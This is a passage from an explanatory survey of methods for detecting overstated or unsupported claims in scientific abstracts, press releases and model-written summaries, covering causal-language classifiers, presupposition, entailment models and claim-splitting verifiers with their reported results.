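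Even a perfect hedge detector would miss unsupported conclusions written as plain fact, because it finds only doubt that the writer has expressed. The contest labeled every sentence without a hedge "factual", whether or not the claim was supported, so an unsupported conclusion stated plainly gets the same label as a measurement.

### Grading causal claims

Causal claims are a better target because they come in recognisable degrees of strength. In *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, Yu, Li and Wang (2019) sorted sentences from the conclusions of medical abstracts into four classes. The examples below are press-release sentences from a follow-up, *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which used nearly the same classes.

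| Class | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship stated | – | "Many rheumatoid arthritis patients not getting recommended drugs." |
| Correlational | "associated with", "predictor" | "Suicide risk greater for people living at higher elevations." |
| Conditional causal | "may increase", "might lead to" | Being overweight or obese in middle age "may increase the risk of certain dementias." |
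| Direct causal | "increase", "reduce", "lead to" | "Traffic noise increases the risk of having a stroke." |

People can apply these classes consistently. Two annotators who labelled the conclusions of 30 abstracts in the 2019 study agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.98). The team trained several classifiers on 3,061 labelled sentences. The best used BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.88. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The classifier was weakest on conditional causal claims (F1 0.82), which made up only 7% of the sentences.

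Its mistakes show how much it relied on particular words. It made errors on sentences that contained causal words but reported no finding, such as a remark that nurses' training "is critical to achieving positive results". It also made errors when a noun expressed the causal claim, as in "the key role of" exercise in children's health.

Yu and colleagues ran the classifier on the conclusions of 37,746 observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments. Such studies are good at finding associations but much weaker at establishing causes. Yet of the 28,217 English-language papers whose conclusions stated a relationship, 32.4% made at least one direct causal claim, and 21.7% made only direct causal claims. The classifier's 32.4% is plausible, since an earlier team that read obesity and nutrition studies by hand found 31%.

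### Comparing a summary with its source

A claim's grade measures its strength, and grading the source as well gives a standard to compare it with. The diabetes summary from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* is a good test case. The four classes can be numbered from 0 (no relationship) to 3 (direct causal).

1. The abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes. "Associated with" makes this correlational, so it gets a 1.
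2. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". "Lowers" is a causal verb with no hedge, so the summary gets a 3.
3. The summary's grade is higher than the source's, so the summary exaggerates.

"Lowered" would still be graded 3, though the tense check used by Peters and Chin-Yee could miss it. "May lower the risk" would be graded 2, which is still stronger than the source. "Women with more healthy factors had a lower risk" would be graded only 1, because "lower" is an adjective there. Small changes in grammar can therefore change the grade substantially, and a classifier has to grade both sentences correctly.

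*An NLP Analysis of Exaggerated Claims in Science News* (Li, Zhang and Yu, 2017) introduces the problem with headlines about a single study. One was "Exercise is contagious, especially if you are a men", while another used "may be contagious" and a third used "can be". Li and colleagues grouped "can" with "may", but the 2020 press-release study counted "can" plus a causal verb as a direct causal claim. Both choices are defensible, since "chocolate can reduce the risk of heart disease" is firmer than "may reduce" but weaker than "reduces".

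The 2017 classifier relied mostly on word counts and was trained on claims that another team had graded by hand. It scored 0.72 on claims from journals and 0.61 on claims from press releases and news stories. Hedging words appeared in 75.6% of the journals' correlational claims, but also in 70.6% of their direct causal ones. The list of hedges included "suggest" and "indicate that", which scientists use with claims of every strength, so the presence of a hedge is little help in judging how strong a claim is.

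Li and colleagues also gave two graduate students about 50 of the correlational and causal statements that the classifier got wrong. The students scored only 0.44 and 0.63. This suggests that the near-perfect agreement in the 2019 study came partly from clear rules and trained annotators. The scores don't show how well people grade ordinary sentences, because these statements were chosen to be hard.

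The 2020 study compared grades on a much larger scale, with 16,431 pairs of observational papers and press releases. In 6,244 pairs, the paper's conclusion was purely correlational. Yu and colleagues counted a press release in this group as exaggerated if its headline made a direct causal claim, and looked at the first two sentences only if the headline made no claim. By this rule, 1,391 of the 6,244 press releases (22%) exaggerated. The rate was 25.3% for universities and 16.7% for journal publishers.

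That 22% depends on how differences in wording are classified. An earlier team graded 462 British press releases by hand on a seven-step scale and reported that 33% exaggerated. When they merged some of the steps, the rate fell to 19%. On a finer scale, more differences in wording count as exaggeration, and nobody has established which differences mislead readers enough to be counted.

The 2020 study scored its classifiers only on single sentences. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) tested whether classifiers could correctly identify exaggerated pairs. They assembled 663 pairs of sentences, one from an abstract and one from the press release about it. Experts' grades showed that 144 of the press releases exaggerated the finding, 113 downplayed it and 406 matched it.

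Wright and Augenstein tried two approaches. In the first, a language model read both sentences and filled in a blank at the end of a prompt such as "Reporters claim … The reporters claims are". Words like "mistaken" counted as exaggeration and words like "preliminary" as downplaying. The second graded each sentence separately and compared the grades. They trained each approach partly on data from the other. The best macro-F1 was 0.47 for the first approach and 0.61 for the second. The second had an advantage, as they acknowledge, because the correct answers also came from comparing grades.

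A score of 0.61 is a long way below 0.88, partly because an error in grading either sentence can make the comparison wrong. The system also graded individual sentences less accurately, scoring only about 0.64 on press-release sentences and 0.65 on abstracts, although it had learned from the sentences that Yu's team had labelled. It used a different language model, and different experts had graded the test sentences. Inconsistent labelling of "can" may be part of the reason, since it was labelled direct causal in the press-release training sentences but conditional causal in the test sentences. That would fit the errors, because the hardest pairs had one conditional causal sentence and one direct causal sentence.

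These scores are now mostly of historical interest because the language models behind them are small by current standards. Trained classifiers remain useful for very large collections. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), for example, ran one on about 92,000 abstracts to study whether the authors' country, seniority and team size are associated with causal wording. Other researchers prompt a general-purpose model. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to look for hedges and "boosters" (words that strengthen a claim) and to rate the claim from 1 to 10. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* scores the certainty of model-written text from 1 to 6.

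Prompting a model for a score saves the work of labelling thousands of sentences, but a 7 out of 10 has no fixed meaning, whereas "direct causal" has a written definition that another team can apply. Even a better model can't recover facts that the sentence leaves out. Asking a model to score a claim against its evidence is a different task.

### Conclusions that a sentence takes for granted

A sentence can commit its writer to a conclusion without asserting it. "She didn't realise that the drug was harmful" takes the harm for granted, even though the sentence is negative, whereas "She didn't claim that the drug was harmful" leaves open whether it was. Linguists call verbs like "realise" factive and the content taken for granted a presupposition. Readers may be less likely to question a presupposition because the sentence seems to be about something else.

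*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) looked for wording that makes claims too strong in Wikipedia's edit history. Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view, and editors often note when they change a sentence for that reason. One article said that research had "revealed that the Meditation technique produces a unique state". An editor changed "revealed" to "indicated", so the sentence no longer presented the research result as an established fact.

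In a sample of 100 edits to disputed Wikipedia articles, only three concerned factive verbs. Another 25 involved words that imply an extra claim, such as "murdered" instead of "killed", which adds that the killing was unlawful and planned. Eleven involved assertive verbs such as "claimed", which casts doubt on a statement, whereas "said" does not. Four involved hedges. The remaining 57 involved more openly slanted words, such as "fantastic" or "terrorist". Disputed Wikipedia articles probably contain more slanted words than research summaries do, so these proportions may not apply to those summaries.

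Recasens and colleagues then trained a model to find the word that made a sentence biased. For each word, the model checked lists of factive verbs, hedges and emotive terms, looked at the two words on either side, and estimated the chance that the word was the biased one. Its first guess was right 34% of the time, and the right word was among its top three guesses 59% of the time. People did only slightly better. The task was easier than real detection because every test sentence was one that an editor had already changed by replacing or deleting a single word. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) used a newer language model that also rewrites the sentence. In its example, the verb "exposed" presupposes that the politician John McCain is unprincipled.

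Recasens and colleagues point out that a factive verb is unbiased when people generally accept the fact it presupposes, so there is nothing wrong with "the studies revealed that smoking causes lung cancer". A word list can direct a reader to "revealed", but the reader still has to know whether the claim that follows it is established.

### A rule list and a rhetoric score

Lin and Yeh (2026) tried to turn such knowledge into rules in *meta-pipe*, a system of language-model agents that carries out a systematic review, from the literature search to the finished manuscript. Its last stage scans the manuscript for 12 patterns of overclaiming. The right-hand column below adds what a checker would have to know besides the wording.

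| Pattern | Also needed |
|---|---|
| Causal verb for non-randomised data | Study design |
| Claim about people outside the study population | Who took part |
| "Clearly" or "proves" for an uncertain finding | Confidence interval |
| Conclusion about an outcome nobody measured | Outcomes measured |
| Definite statement although the studies disagree | Variation between studies |
| "No effect" from studies too small to find one | Sample size |
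| Long-term claim from a short study | Length of follow-up |
| Superiority over a treatment nobody tested | Treatments compared |
| Statistical significance presented as importance | Size of the effect |
| Benefits stressed and harms played down | Harms found |
| Recommendation with no level of evidence | Nothing |
| "First" or "most effective" with no citation | Nothing |

The list goes well beyond causal language and covers most of the forms of overreach described earlier. However, 10 of the 12 patterns depend on facts about the studies. An earlier stage of the system records many of these facts, such as study design, sample size and confidence intervals, which gives the system an advantage over a program that is given only the text. Lin and Yeh have not measured how many overclaims the scan finds or how many of its flags are correct.

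Whether a claim is too strong can depend on its context as well as its wording. Suppose a report on a cohort study, which follows people without assigning them to smoke, says "Smoking caused increased mortality". A single cohort study can't prove this, but decades of other evidence do, so whether the sentence should be flagged depends on whether it describes the one study or the state of knowledge. Similarly, "No difference in mortality was found" may be literally accurate for two trials with 200 patients in total, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that there is no difference.

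*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) looks instead for mismatches in style. It compares 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, other people, and models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bakhshi separates genuine markers of a writer's commitment, such as "judging by the biopsy results", from "performed hesitancy". Performed hesitancy sounds cautious without identifying anything uncertain, as in "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". Model texts had about 11 instances of it per 100 sentences, and both human groups had about six.

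This is a useful warning for anyone who counts hedges, because a text can score as cautious while hedging nothing in particular. Bakhshi's overall measure of mismatch is less convincing:

divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) / (genuine markers + 1)

All three quantities in the formula are rates per sentence, and none of them measures evidence. The average divergence was 0.017 for models, 0.009 for experts and 0.012 for other people. Genuine markers averaged between 0.18 and 0.28 per sentence, so the denominator varied only from 1.18 to 1.28 between groups, and the score depended almost entirely on the numerator. The genuine markers also include "certainly" and "clearly", so an overconfident adverb can lower a text's divergence.

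Another weakness of the comparison is that Bakhshi instructed the models, but not the human writers, to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi suspects that this reduced performed hesitancy in the model texts, but it could just as easily have encouraged phrases like "no easy answers". A language model probably also did the labelling, since Bakhshi reports using one without formally checking it against human readers.

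### The same words after different studies

Suppose a report states that "the tutoring programme raised test scores". The sentence is fair if researchers assigned pupils to tutoring at random and found a clear difference. It is too strong if they surveyed pupils who had chosen tutoring, because those pupils may have been keener to begin with. The wording is the same in both cases, so every classifier described here would have to give it the same grade.

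The 2020 press-release study dealt with this by adding a second classifier that used each paper's title and abstract to separate observational studies from clinical trials (F1 0.95). That works for medical papers, which usually describe their design in the abstract, but a chatbot's answer often doesn't mention the design. Knowing the design also isn't always enough, since a randomised trial can be too small to support its conclusion.

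Comparing the grade of a summary sentence with the grade of its source sentence removes some of these false alarms, but it misses any overstatement the summary copies from the source, because both sentences get the same grade.

Many overreaching claims contain no wording that a classifier could detect. "He was angry" has no hedge, causal verb or factive verb, whether the writer saw him throw a telephone directory or only saw him leave early. The breast-cancer trial is a harder case. Its published conclusion ("at least as effective") and the rewritten one ("not more effective") overreach in opposite directions. The 2020 scheme grades a denial of a causal effect the same as an assertion of one, so it would grade both as direct causal claims, a grade that is acceptable for a randomised trial.

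## Can an entailment model tell whether the evidence supports a sentence?

An entailment model, unlike a wording classifier, takes the evidence as input as well as the claim. It should put most overreaching claims in its third class, "leaves it open". Whether it does depends partly on the definition of entailment, and the researchers who started this line of work chose a generous one.

### What counts as entailment

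In logic, a text entails a claim only if the claim can't be false while the text is true. That is too strict for most uses of language, so Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini relaxed it when they organised the first contest for programs that recognise entailment. Under their definition, published in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a text entails a claim if one can infer the claim's meaning from the text's, as people would typically interpret them. Under a later version, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats, a text entails a claim, H, if a human reader "would infer that H is most likely true".

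Both versions allow plausible inferences. One text in the 2005 contest mentioned a shootout at an airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and it was paired with the claim that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers noticed that he might have been wounded in 1993 and died the next year, but they marked the claim as entailed because the inference was very probable. They also counted "Peugeot manufactures cars" as following from a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's car factory.

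These decisions make sense for a search engine but are awkward for detecting overreach, because an overreaching conclusion is often plausible too. The contest also gives little guidance on hard cases, because PASCAL's guidelines told annotators to avoid examples where the inference had some probability but not a clearly very high one. The claim that treatment A beat comparator B in the breast-cancer trial, with a probability of about 78%, is such an example.

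In *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), Korman, Mack and colleagues argue that a text can make a claim very probable without entailing it. From "John entered a million-ticket raffle", any reader would infer that "John lost the raffle" is most probably true, but the text leaves open who won. They propose that a text entails a claim if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim itself, and not just that it is probably true.

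This definition is more useful here, because going from "A is probably better" to "A is better" is a common form of overreach. But "justified" is hard to apply, because someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to state a conclusion outright, and people often disagree about borderline inferences. Whether a conclusion is justified also depends on what the reader knows. Korman and colleagues point out that a chemist can infer the colour of FeSO₄·7H₂O from a sentence about ferrous sulfate heptahydrate, while most people can't. Similarly, a cancer specialist who knows how much worse a drug can perform and still count as "as effective" could draw a conclusion from a hazard ratio that a general reader could not.

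### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter standard. It defines attribution as the accurate use of source documents to support generated text. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to the source, …" with the statement filled in. If a text says only that John's chances in a raffle were poor, "According to the text, John lost the raffle" fails the test. The test suits neutral register well because it restores the mention of a source that a flat statement leaves out.

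The test needs a statement with a clear meaning. If a chatbot answers "he was 25 years old", the listener has to expand this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before checking it. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators first read each output without the source and say whether they could interpret it. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported the output. They could use some reasoning, such as working out Harrison's age from his date of birth, but could not make assumptions beyond the text. They also had to reject an output that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details.

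The researchers tried this on summaries of 200 news articles. Among the summaries that annotators could interpret, 99.4% passed when the system copied sentences from the article, and 87.2% when it wrote its own. Only 54.1% of the highlights that journalists had written for the same articles passed. Because professional summaries often fail this test, a failure doesn't necessarily indicate harmful overreach.

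Like any comparison with a source text, the test passes a sentence that repeats an unsupported conclusion from the source. Rashkin and colleagues accept this and leave source quality to separate measures.

### From a text to a score

Automatic checkers replace the listener with an entailment model. A typical one works in four steps.

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that a checker can test separately.
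2. For each claim, a search program finds the most relevant passage in the source.
3. The entailment model reads the passage and the claim together and produces three probabilities, which add up to 1.
4. The program combines the entailment probabilities into one score.

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, gives the formula in its plainest form:

score = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ *P*(entailment | *e*ⱼ, *c*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of claims, *c*ⱼ is one of them and *e*ⱼ is the passage found for it. A high score means poor support. If a text contains three claims with entailment probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, their average is 0.65 and the score is 0.35. Because the average partly hides the poorly supported claim, some systems combine the probabilities differently.

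Studies of these checkers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Cherif obtained an AUC of only 0.584 because the entailment scores were almost the same for every answer. However, the experiment was a poor fit for the method. Cherif tested whether short answers from small language models were correct, not whether a source supported them, and only one of the three question sets included passages of evidence.

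Step 2 deserves more attention than it usually gets because it determines what the checker is checking. Suppose the source is the whole breast-cancer abstract and the claim is that A was at least as effective as B. The best-matching passage is the abstract's conclusion, so the entailment probability should be close to 1. If the source contains only the results, the right answer becomes "leaves it open", both for this claim and for the rewritten one ("not more effective"). Anyone comparing a claim with the data should therefore remove the source's conclusions first. The model would then have to work out what an interval from 0.74 to 1.14 implies, which would be hard for a classifier that learned from pairs of ordinary sentences.

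### SummaC and the trained verifiers

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models did badly. One team found that a standard model was right 52% of the time at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, barely better than chance. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to input length, because the models had learned from pairs of single sentences but researchers were giving them whole documents.

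Their example is a document of four sentences with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. When the entailment model read everything at once, it gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary. Then they ran the model on every pair of sentences and got these entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
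| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simplest version of SummaC takes the highest number in each column, which is the strongest support from any document sentence. That gives 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence is now obvious. The summary's score is the average, 0.67. A second version uses the whole column, since a single outlier can mislead. It sorts the column's probabilities into 50 bins and learns from examples how much weight to give each bin. On a benchmark that combined six collections of labelled summaries, this version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, five points better than earlier methods.

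Comparing sentences in pairs can miss overreach. Suppose a source says "The drug shrank tumours by 40%. All the experiments were in mice." A summary that keeps only the first sentence gets a nearly perfect score, because the caveat is in a different sentence. A fair conclusion that draws on two source sentences may also get a low score, since neither sentence supports it alone.

Later systems replaced ordinary entailment models with verifiers, which are trained specifically to decide whether a text supports a claim. Two widely used verifiers are AlignScore (2023) and MiniCheck (2024). *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compares both with an ordinary entailment model and a 14-billion-parameter language model acting as judge, all on the same sentences. The sentences came from three benchmarks of model-written text: RAGTruth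 (summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions), TofuEval (summaries of meetings) and RAGBench (short answers). The table gives the AUC for detecting unsupported sentences.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

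Training specifically for this task helped on the first two benchmarks, and the judge did best on all three. MiniCheck scored 0.792 on RAGTruth when given the source in five separate chunks, and 0.831 when given the whole source at once. SummaC had to split documents because its entailment model couldn't process long ones well. A verifier that can process long documents does better when it gets them whole, which should also help it detect a caveat a few sentences away.

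These numbers measure unsupported content in general. RAGTruth's annotators marked details that are missing from the source and statements that conflict with it, and Bouke doesn't score overreaching conclusions separately. An invented date is probably easier to catch than a "lowers" that should have been "was associated with", so the AUC for overreach alone may well be lower.

### Taking the source away

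Bouke's main subject is a different method that needs no verifier. It relies on the fact that a language model can calculate how probable a given sentence is. The method calculates this twice, once with the source in front of the model and once without. If the sentence rests on the source, its probability should fall when the source disappears. For a sentence with *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), the measure is

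gap = (1/*n*) × Σ [log *p*(token | source) − log *p*(token | no source)]

where each probability also takes into account the words that come before. If the source makes every token four times as probable, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the source changes nothing, the gap is 0, and the method flags the sentence as unsupported.

On RAGTruth, the gap had an AUC of 0.745, slightly better than the ordinary entailment model and well below MiniCheck. The AUC fell to 0.690 when every sentence was scored with the whole answer's gap instead of its own. A combined version reached 0.773 by adding perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to the model), sentence length, and the effect of removing one chunk of the source at a time. With a very small language model, the method had an AUC of 0.717 and used about a forty-seventh of the judge's compute. MiniCheck used less than twice the compute of that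 smallest version and was much more accurate, so the reduction in compute matters mainly to someone who has no suitable verifier.

The idea has a deeper problem with inferential overreach, because a sentence can depend on a source that doesn't support it. An overreaching conclusion usually comes from the source. A model gives "Treatment A works better than comparator B" a much higher probability after reading that the median was 5.4 months on A and 3.4 on B, so the gap would be large and the sentence would pass. Bouke warns that an unsupported sentence can go undetected in this way when the topic of the source suggests it. The opposite error affects well-known facts. A language model gives "smoking causes lung cancer" a high probability with or without a source, so the method may flag it even when the source states exactly that. This is likely one reason the gap did worst on RAGBench's short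 answers, which a model can often give from memory.

### Splitting claims and finding evidence

Large language models can also do the entailment step themselves. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) try to make them do it more carefully by giving them a fixed procedure. The model splits a sentence into smaller claims, looks in the source for evidence for or against each one, and labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral (the source leaves it open). The sentence counts as supported only if the source entails every claim. In their example, a sentence says that charity can be wrong when people do it with the wrong intentions and when it perpetuates dependency. The source supports only one of these claims, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

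They compared this procedure with simply asking whether the source supports the sentence. They tested both on three collections of model-written text: statements from AI search engines, long answers to questions, and summaries of dialogue. The procedure raised the accuracy of four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 73.2% to 80.2% on the search-engine statements but gained only 1.0 and 1.4 points on the other two collections. Four non-reasoning models gained about half as much on average, and all four got worse on the dialogue summaries.

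Splitting did not produce the gain. In a smaller test with 100 examples from each collection, Eliav and colleagues added the parts of the procedure one at a time. The averages below cover all eight models and three collections.

| Instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Just ask | 74.1% |
| Split into claims | 73.3% |
| Also separate "neutral" from "contradicted" | 75.0% |
| Also find the evidence for each claim | 76.4% |

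The differences are small, but they make sense, because shorter claims don't help if the model still judges them from a general impression of the source. Two of the researchers read some of the models' reasoning and found that the models handled the evidence correctly for about 70% of claims without the instructions and for 97% to 98% with them.

MiniCheck did much worse here than in Bouke's comparison. Its accuracy was 60.2%, 55.6% and 66.2% on the three collections, below all eight language models even when those models had no special instructions. The two comparisons used different collections and different measures, AUC in Bouke's and accuracy here. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks sentences, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold that separates supported from unsupported sentences. A verifier can therefore rank sentences well but still classify many of them wrongly because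 its threshold doesn't suit unfamiliar text.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, go back to a separate entailment model, partly because it can run on an ordinary graphics card. A small language model copies out the claims word for word, so that it doesn't quietly correct them. The program cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, giving up to 31 overlapping passages that range from the full document to a sentence or so. It then gives each claim a score:

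claim score = highest *P*(entailment) − highest *P*(contradiction)

The highest support and contradiction values can come from different passages. A claim that one passage supports at 0.95 and another contradicts at 0.05 scores 0.90. A claim that the source never addresses might have 0.04 for both and score 0. The program flags the whole text if any claim scores 0 or less, so it can catch overreaching claims, which often contradict nothing.

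That rule makes the system very sensitive but not very specific. On a set of news summaries, it caught at least 96% of the bad ones, while a simpler method, in which the same entailment model read each article and summary in one go, caught 52%. But between 36% and 42% of the system's flags were false alarms, compared with 17% for the simpler method. Its F1 was 0.73 to 0.77, against 0.64 for the simpler method. On dialogue summaries, its best F1 was 0.36, and more than three quarters of its flags were wrong. On biomedical questions, which are closest to the medical abstracts discussed earlier, its F1 ranged from 0.46 to 0.67 depending on which language model extracted the claims, while a crude measure of similarity between answer and source scored 0.60.

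We can't tell from the news result whether splitting the text or cutting up the source made the difference, because the system did both. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not compare their system with MiniCheck, its closest rival. CLATTER's results suggest that finding the right passage may have mattered more.

### When the split loses the "because"

All methods that split sentences assume that a sentence says no more than its parts do. Eliav and colleagues state this openly: the claims, taken together, should mean the same as the original sentence. A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a clinic's report contains these three sentences:

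> The clinic began sending text reminders in March. Between February and June, missed appointments fell from 18% to 12%. A new bus route to the clinic opened in April.

A chatbot summarises it as "Missed appointments fell from 18% to 12% because the clinic began sending text reminders." A program might split this into two claims:

- Missed appointments fell from 18% to 12%.
- The clinic began sending text reminders.

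Both claims appear almost word for word in the report, so an entailment model might give them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99. By the formula above, the summary's score is 1 − 0.985 = 0.015, close to the perfect score of 0. But the report doesn't state that the reminders caused the fall, and the bus route is an obvious alternative explanation. The only unsupported part of the sentence was the word "because", and splitting the sentence removed it. Splitting "The clinic began sending text reminders, and missed appointments therefore fell" would leave much the same two claims and lose the same causal link.

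A complete split would include a third claim, that the reminders caused the fall. If the model gave this a probability of 0.05, the average would drop to 0.67, and CLATTER's rule would reject the sentence. The original failure therefore came from the split, which left out the causal claim, rather than from the entailment model. In the hand-read sample from CLATTER, the two reasoning models' splits covered the full meaning of the sentence 92% and 95% of the time. These figures are encouraging, but they come from only 40 sentences for each model and don't distinguish lost links from other omissions. The other system copies claims word for word, but it would still lose the causal claim if it cut the sentence at "because".

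Leaving the sentence whole avoids this problem but can create another. SummaC would compare the full sentence with one sentence of the report at a time. No sentence in the report mentions both the reminders and the missed appointments, so the score would probably be low, as it should be. But "The clinic began sending text reminders, and missed appointments fell from 18% to 12%" would get a low score for the same reason, although the report fully supports it.

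The safest approach is to check the parts first, then the original sentence, against the full passage. Similarly, Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries because two statements that are each attributable to an article can still give a false account when combined, for example by reversing the order of events.

Even a checker that keeps the causal link may approve it. Reminders seem a likely reason for people to remember their appointments, and many readers of the report would infer that the reminders helped. If entailment is defined to include whatever a typical reader would think most likely true, an entailment model could reasonably accept the causal claim.

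### A test on clinical-trial summaries

The most direct test of whether entailment scores detect unsupported claims gave a discouraging result. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) took 200 records from a public registry of clinical trials and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise each one for doctors, for patients and for the organisations that pay for treatment. This produced 1,800 summaries. Williams prompted the models to use only the record and to say when information was missing. A small entailment model then compared every sentence with the trial record, and the average entailment probability was the summary's score.

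A human annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). The lowest-rated aspect was unsupported claims, meaning claims that go beyond what the trial data support. It averaged 1.55, compared with 2.29 for the next lowest, factual accuracy. If entailment scores detected unsupported claims, summaries with higher scores should have had higher ratings on that aspect, but the rank correlation was practically zero (−0.058, P = 0.686). The scores correlated somewhat better with the combined ratings for all six aspects (0.304).

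With only 51 summaries, this result can't rule out a relationship. The usual approximation, which Williams applies to other correlations in the paper, transforms *r* so that its standard error is about 1/√(51 − 3), or 0.144. For *r* = −0.058, this gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.22, so a strong positive correlation is unlikely but a weak one is possible. There was also only one annotator, so we don't know whether a second would have given similar ratings. Most of the ratings were near the bottom of a three-point scale, which leaves little variation for any score to match.

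The choice of entailment model is a bigger reservation. Williams used a small version of DeBERTa, whereas the ordinary entailment model in Bouke's comparison was a large version and ranked unsupported sentences clearly better than chance. Williams also gave the model the trial record as a single block, much like the setup that failed in the SummaC example. The average entailment probabilities were only 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini. If these were accurate, the trial records would support few of the sentences in the summaries, which is unlikely given that the summaries averaged 2.29 out of 3 for factual accuracy. It seems more likely that the model had trouble matching ordinary prose with a registry entry. MiniCheck or a large language model might have done better on the same 51 summaries.

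An entailment model should give a low entailment probability to claims that are consistent with a text but don't follow from it, because they belong in the "leaves it open" class. This conflicts with the paper's other explanation, that entailment only measures whether a sentence is consistent with the record, so a plausible invention that contradicts nothing will get a normal score. If the model gave such claims high scores, it was making mistakes that a better model could make less often.

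In the paper's main experiment, Williams gave the models related research abstracts to read before they wrote their summaries, and the average entailment probability rose by 0.0125 (P < 0.0001). With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a tiny change can be statistically significant. Since entailment probability had almost no correlation with the ratings for unsupported claims, the increase is no evidence that the new summaries contained fewer of them.

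## When is an unstated inference fair, and when is it an error?

To check whether a text supports a claim, someone must first decide how much a reader may infer from the text. This is especially hard with conversations because speakers leave so much out. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes a conversation in which Greg tells Betsy, whom he calls "honey", that he has to stay late at work and asks her to pick up Johnny. She can't, and she reminds Greg that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary mentions "their son Johnny", although neither speaker calls Johnny a son.

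Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, a plausible conclusion drawn from indirect cues but never stated in the source. Most readers would draw the same conclusion, and it is probably right, but Johnny could be a grandson, a foster child or Betsy's son from an earlier marriage.

### What speakers leave unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, from 1975, explains why Greg and Betsy don't say who Johnny is. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, and Greg and Betsy both already know. Someone reading a summary doesn't, so the summariser has a reason to add it.

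The maxim also supports the opposite inference, that something left unsaid is false. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) point out in *Local Textual Inference* that if Sue says she has four children, we tend to conclude that she doesn't have five, because she would have said so. A speaker can therefore leave something out because both speakers already know it or because it isn't true, and a summariser has to guess which.

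The cues can also be ambiguous. In another example from the dialogue study, Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton "their daughter", but nothing in these lines rules out that Peyton is Cameron's partner. The same word, "honey", helps support the inference that Betsy is Greg's partner.

Grice's argument is about people talking to each other, so it offers little support for inferences from data. When a table of trial results leaves out the cause of a difference, that isn't because everyone already knows it. The maxim is therefore a reason to accept "their son", but not "the drug works better".

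### The dialogue study and its detectors

Ferracane and colleagues had GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarise short chats written by linguists, from the SAMSum collection, and spoken dialogues from DialogSum. Two professional fact-checkers marked the words in each summary that the conversation contradicted or didn't support, and one of the researchers sorted these errors into types.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of all the errors by the two language models, compared with 1% of the errors by BART, an older and smaller system. The comparison with BART is imprecise because its errors came from earlier projects with their own annotators and instructions. The gap is still too wide to dismiss, and it makes sense that a model that understands conversations better would also read more into them.

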